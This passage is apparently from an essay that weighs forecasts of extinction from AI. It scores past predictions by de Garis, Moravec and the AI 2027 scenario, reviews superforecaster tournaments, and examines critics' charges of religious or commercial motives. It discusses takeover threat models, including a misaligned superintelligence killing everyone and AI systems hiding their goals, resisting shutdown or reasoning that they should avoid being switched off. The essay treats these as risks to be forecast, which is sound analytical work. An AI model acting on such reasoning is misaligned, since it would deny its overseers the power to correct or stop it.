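A forecaster who changed only premise 5 would have to cut its probability from 40% to less than 0.8% to bring Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate below 0.1%. That would take very good evidence that people could contain systems more capable than any they have tested. Several moderate doubts could also bring the estimate below 0.1%, since halving the probabilities of all six premises gives 0.08%, but the doubts would have to be largely separate. If they all came from one belief, such as that AI will soon stop improving, the estimate would be no more certain than that belief. The forecaster would also need a reason to dismiss gradual displacement.

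To reach a total of 95%, a forecaster would have to give the six premises an average probability of about 99%. The forecaster would have to be nearly sure that no treaty, war or technical obstacle will stop people from building such systems. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this step by making their forecast conditional on someone building them. On a page of their book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they explain that the book's title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They still have to be nearly sure of every later step.

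Many routes to disaster could also add up to near certainty if they were independent. Ten such routes, each with a 26% chance, would together give a 95% chance of disaster. But the routes to an AI disaster are not independent, because a reliable way of aligning AI systems, or a ban that governments could enforce, would close many of them at once.

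## How reliable the forecasters have been

Most estimates of the risk from superintelligence rest on personal judgement. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction yet, but many of the forecasters also made predictions whose dates have passed, and we can use those to check their judgement.

### Brains, atoms and robots

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | By December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
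| De Garis, 1990s | An artificial brain of a billion neurons | 2001 | Missed: the hardware had room for about 75 million, and no working brain came of it |
| De Garis, 2008 | Memory that stores one bit on each atom | About 2020 | Missed |
| De Garis, 1989 | Artilects become technically possible | 2009–2039 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Warwick, 1997 | Robots with the brain power of cats | 2002 | Missed |
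| Warwick, 1997 | Robots more intelligent than people | 2007–2047 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers with the processing power of a brain | 2020s | Roughly right, on his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec, 1999 | Person-sized robots that vacuum, dust and take out the rubbish | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1999 | A freely moving machine with a human intellect | 2040 | Open |

Warwick's dates come from the blurb of *March of the Machines*, so his publisher may have written them. Moravec's come from two articles, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) and *Rise of the Robots* (1999). He thought matching the brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. By 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion simple calculations a second.

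His predictions about robots did worse. By 2010 many homes had a robot vacuum cleaner, but it could not dust or take out the rubbish. Moravec had observed in *Mind Children* that it is easier to give a computer an adult's score on an intelligence test than a one-year-old's ability to see and move. AI can now prove theorems but cannot yet clean a house, which fits that observation much better than his timetable.

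All four failed predictions were for a single, fairly near date. Three of the four open predictions have windows of 25 years or more, which are hard to get wrong, so the forecasters deserve little credit for them so far. Vinge's window ends first, in 2030.

### De Garis's engineering and his politics

De Garis was wrong about the route to intelligent machines as well as the dates. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks running on ordinary chips, not the evolved circuits in quantum computers that he predicted.

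His social predictions have been somewhat more accurate. He expected the argument over intelligent machines to spread from specialists to the public, and political parties to form around it. He predicted that people would then panic, assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and sabotage robot factories.

The argument has reached the public and election campaigns. Before the American midterms of November 2026, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

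Americans have not split into de Garis's Cosmists and Terrans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. De Garis expected groups "murderously opposed to each other", and such groups would be unlikely to switch positions in two years. Majorities of both parties also wanted strict regulation.

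The public doesn't look evenly split either, unlike his lecture audiences. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), only 2% of adults thought AI was advancing too slowly. Pew's question differs from his, since someone can want artilects eventually and still think companies are rushing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want development slowed rather than stopped.

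Many campaigners for a slowdown hold a similar position. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, wants the United States, China and other powers to agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence forever, and wants companies in several countries to build it slowly and openly. De Garis's story has little room for people who want to delay artilects but still build them.

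De Garis foresaw attacks on the heads of AI companies, and there has been some violence, though nothing close to an organised campaign. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a threat from a man who had been linked to an activist group. In April 2026 the company said that someone had thrown a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home and made threats at its headquarters, and that nobody was hurt.

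This partial match does not confirm that a world war will come late in the century. People have attacked new technologies before without starting wars. In 1982, an opponent of nuclear power fired rockets at an unfinished reactor in France. Suppose a bitter public quarrel with a few attacks were certain to come before an artilect war, but would also happen in 90% of the futures without one. Seeing the quarrel would then raise the odds of war by only about 11%. Armed Cosmist and Terran movements would be much stronger evidence.

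### Twenty years away

Like de Garis and Moravec, many forecasters have got dates wrong. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions, made since the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. In 34 of them, the predicted date was 16 to 25 years away. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern, which is a good reason to distrust forecasts of "about twenty years" that come without an explanation.

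Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and people still repeat this. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had reached this conclusion by misreading a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

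Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. Researchers working on artificial general intelligence placed its arrival 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The dates therefore still cluster after the correction. The difference between the two groups could mean that people building general AI know more about it, or that optimists choose to work on it.

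Armstrong and Sotala explained why expertise might not help much in predicting AI. Experts judge best when they face similar cases repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who predicted human-level AI in 1980 got almost no feedback for decades.

They added that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than at predicting a new insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which had gone unsolved for so long that it probably would not be solved soon. They noted that mathematicians rarely predict when such a problem will be solved.

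### Scoring *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains many more checkable predictions than de Garis made. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and races a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, people negotiate a slowdown and the future goes fairly well. In the other, the race continues and a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone.

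The title of *AI 2027* misleads many readers. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the co-authors, suggests reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Events could therefore happen later than in the scenario and still match the forecasters' expectations.

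The results in the table come from two publications in which the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The revenue comparison for September 2026 is from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
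| The leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves 85% of a standard set of software repairs by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects and puts computing power first by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
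| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Probably not, since AI agents can still get in |

In February 2026 the project judged that AI was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, averaged across several categories of prediction. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gives 75%, but computing power would then dominate the result, because seven of the predictions concerned it. By August the project's estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AI would take over all of a leading company's coding in mid-2027.

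The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. In an exchange published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the score was low mostly because they had reduced their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. A score can therefore change when forecasters revise their estimates of the past.

Forecasters tend to grade their own predictions generously, so outside checks are more useful. MIT Technology Review found the scenario largely right about revenue, power use, data centres, coding and hacking but weaker on society, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026). *AI 2027 Tracker* is not connected to the scenario's authors, but it uses their grades as one of its reference points, so it is not fully independent.

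The views of former doubters are better evidence. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the project's models in 2025, expected everything to take longer, and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later they thought many of its predictions were "scarily close" to reality. Some of the scenario's authors had moved their dates later during 2025, closer to FutureSearch's, but they moved them earlier again in early 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

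The authors' biggest error was to predict more public concern about AI than the survey they chose found. They forecast the machines more accurately than they forecast society, whereas de Garis was more accurate about society.

The correct predictions about revenue and coding support the lethal and peaceful endings equally well, because both endings follow the same events up to the point where they split. The predictions are therefore not evidence that the lethal ending will happen, but they do make it harder to dismiss the scenario by arguing that AI could not advance so fast.

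### Forecasters who expected too little

Sceptics have also made bad predictions, and recently theirs have often been worse. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026. Todd, who expected fast AI progress, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted this kind of progress, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

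*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than 50 years. Machines still lack some human abilities, so the first group's forecast has not yet been proved wrong, but it looks much less plausible than it did then.

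Enthusiasts have also made predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site is anonymous and picks the most prominent claims, so its hit rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Another of its misses, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, partly came true in 2026, when Claude reached that share, though only at Amodei's own company.

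As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that if the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, it will take six to eighteen. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have had a large effect on economic output or employment by now. People who assume that new abilities will immediately transform society have therefore also been wrong, which matters for forecasts of gradual displacement.

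The best test of forecasters is the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

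Across all 38 questions, however, which also covered weapons and climate technology, superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's answers.

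The superforecasters underestimated AI, but how much their 0.38% should rise as a result depends on why it was low. The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's premises already gave an 80% chance that people could build the dangerous kind of system by 2070, so raising that to 100% would increase their total by only a quarter. Their low estimate came mostly from doubting that damage would spread until humanity lost power, and an AI's gold medal in mathematics has little bearing on that.

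### Why a good record says little about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters did not agree on a high or a low figure, as they might have if skill at short-term questions carried over to existential risk. A reader therefore cannot use accuracy on the questions about 2025 to pick the right estimate of extinction.

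Short-term forecasts can usually start from past data. A forecaster asked about next year's hydrogen price can take this year's and adjust it. A forecaster asked about human extinction from AI has no past extinctions of that kind to extrapolate from, and no earlier case of a species building something more intelligent than itself. The forecast has to rest on arguments about what goals machines will have and whether people can stop them, and practice at forecasting prices does little to test those arguments.

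Humanity's survival would also be weak evidence against the higher forecasts. Turner gives a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, which leaves about a 67% chance of survival. The median researcher gives a 5% chance over a century, which, if spread evenly, makes survival over ten years about 99.5% likely. If people are still here in 2036, that will raise the odds of the lower estimate relative to Turner's by a factor of about 1.5. If the danger begins only with machines stronger than today's, surviving the years before they exist is even weaker evidence.

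The test also can't confirm Turner's forecast, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to check. Predictions that humanity will survive therefore look right whenever anyone checks them. Forecasters can still be judged on intermediate steps, such as whether AI systems hide their goals or resist shutdown. The next large group of tournament questions closes in 2030, and the results may show whether accuracy over five to eight years is more closely related to views on extinction.

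### An apocalypse for engineers

Few of these forecasts can be scored, so critics often examine the forecasters instead. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared popular books on robotics and AI, including those of Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis, with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that both describe a corrupt or limited present world, a great change to come, and a perfected world afterwards where the saved live in new bodies. In the robotics and AI books, the new bodies are machines and minds survive as software. Geraci also thought such promises helped researchers win attention and funding.

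Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from de Garis, who in 2008 called Cosmism a "scientist's religion" and wrote that its followers would feel they were building gods. But the pattern fits promises of salvation much better than warnings. A forecast in which everyone dies lacks the salvation that makes an apocalypse attractive. Prophets also do not usually make forecasts like Christiano's, which gave a 4% chance that the world would end in the next year.

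Armstrong and Sotala tested a related suspicion, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This counts against that simple form of wishful thinking but does not rule out others.

Even a forecast with a religious origin could still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe expanded from a tiny beginning, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked his theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later found radiation left over from that early universe. Geraci's comparison is a good reason to look harder at claims that forecasters would like to be true, such as immortality through software, but it cannot replace checking them.

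### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics see a commercial motive instead, since a company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The linguist Emily Bender called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction", according to Newsroom America. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear for "regulatory capture", meaning that it was seeking rules that would burden smaller competitors more than itself.

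The charge is plausible enough to check against the rules a company supports. Anthropic backed SB 53, a 2025 California AI safety law that puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a law seems poorly suited to crushing small rivals, although a large company might still benefit by helping to write the standards that everyone later has to follow.

Marketing also cannot explain the worries people had long before there was anything to sell. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half thought it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

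Several people have also given up jobs or risked money to speak out. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the danger. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, and a famous warning can also bring donations, readers and influence.

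People who dismiss the danger have interests of their own. Investors in AI companies could lose money if governments slow development, which is one reason to scrutinize Leading the Future's arguments as carefully as Anthropic's. A researcher who has spent a career building AI may not want to believe the work is dangerous, and a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect.

Motives matter most when readers have to take someone's word. Only Anthropic can see how much of its research Claude leads, so its interest in impressing investors is a fair reason to discount the figure somewhat. But anyone can examine the argument that a system trying to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever Anthropic's interests are.

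### Who chooses to study the danger

Self-selection can skew forecasts even when the forecasters are honest. In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run outcomes of machines that could do most human jobs. The average probability given to an existential catastrophe was 24% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 8% among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. People who attended conferences on general AI were presumably already more inclined to take both its promise and its danger seriously.

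But enthusiasm for general AI does not explain all of the difference. The fourth group, who gave 18%, had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and many of them doubted that progress would be easy. Here too, it is unclear whether studying the danger makes people worry or attracts people who already do. The highly cited researchers were also self-selected, since someone who thought AI likely to end in catastrophe might have chosen another career.
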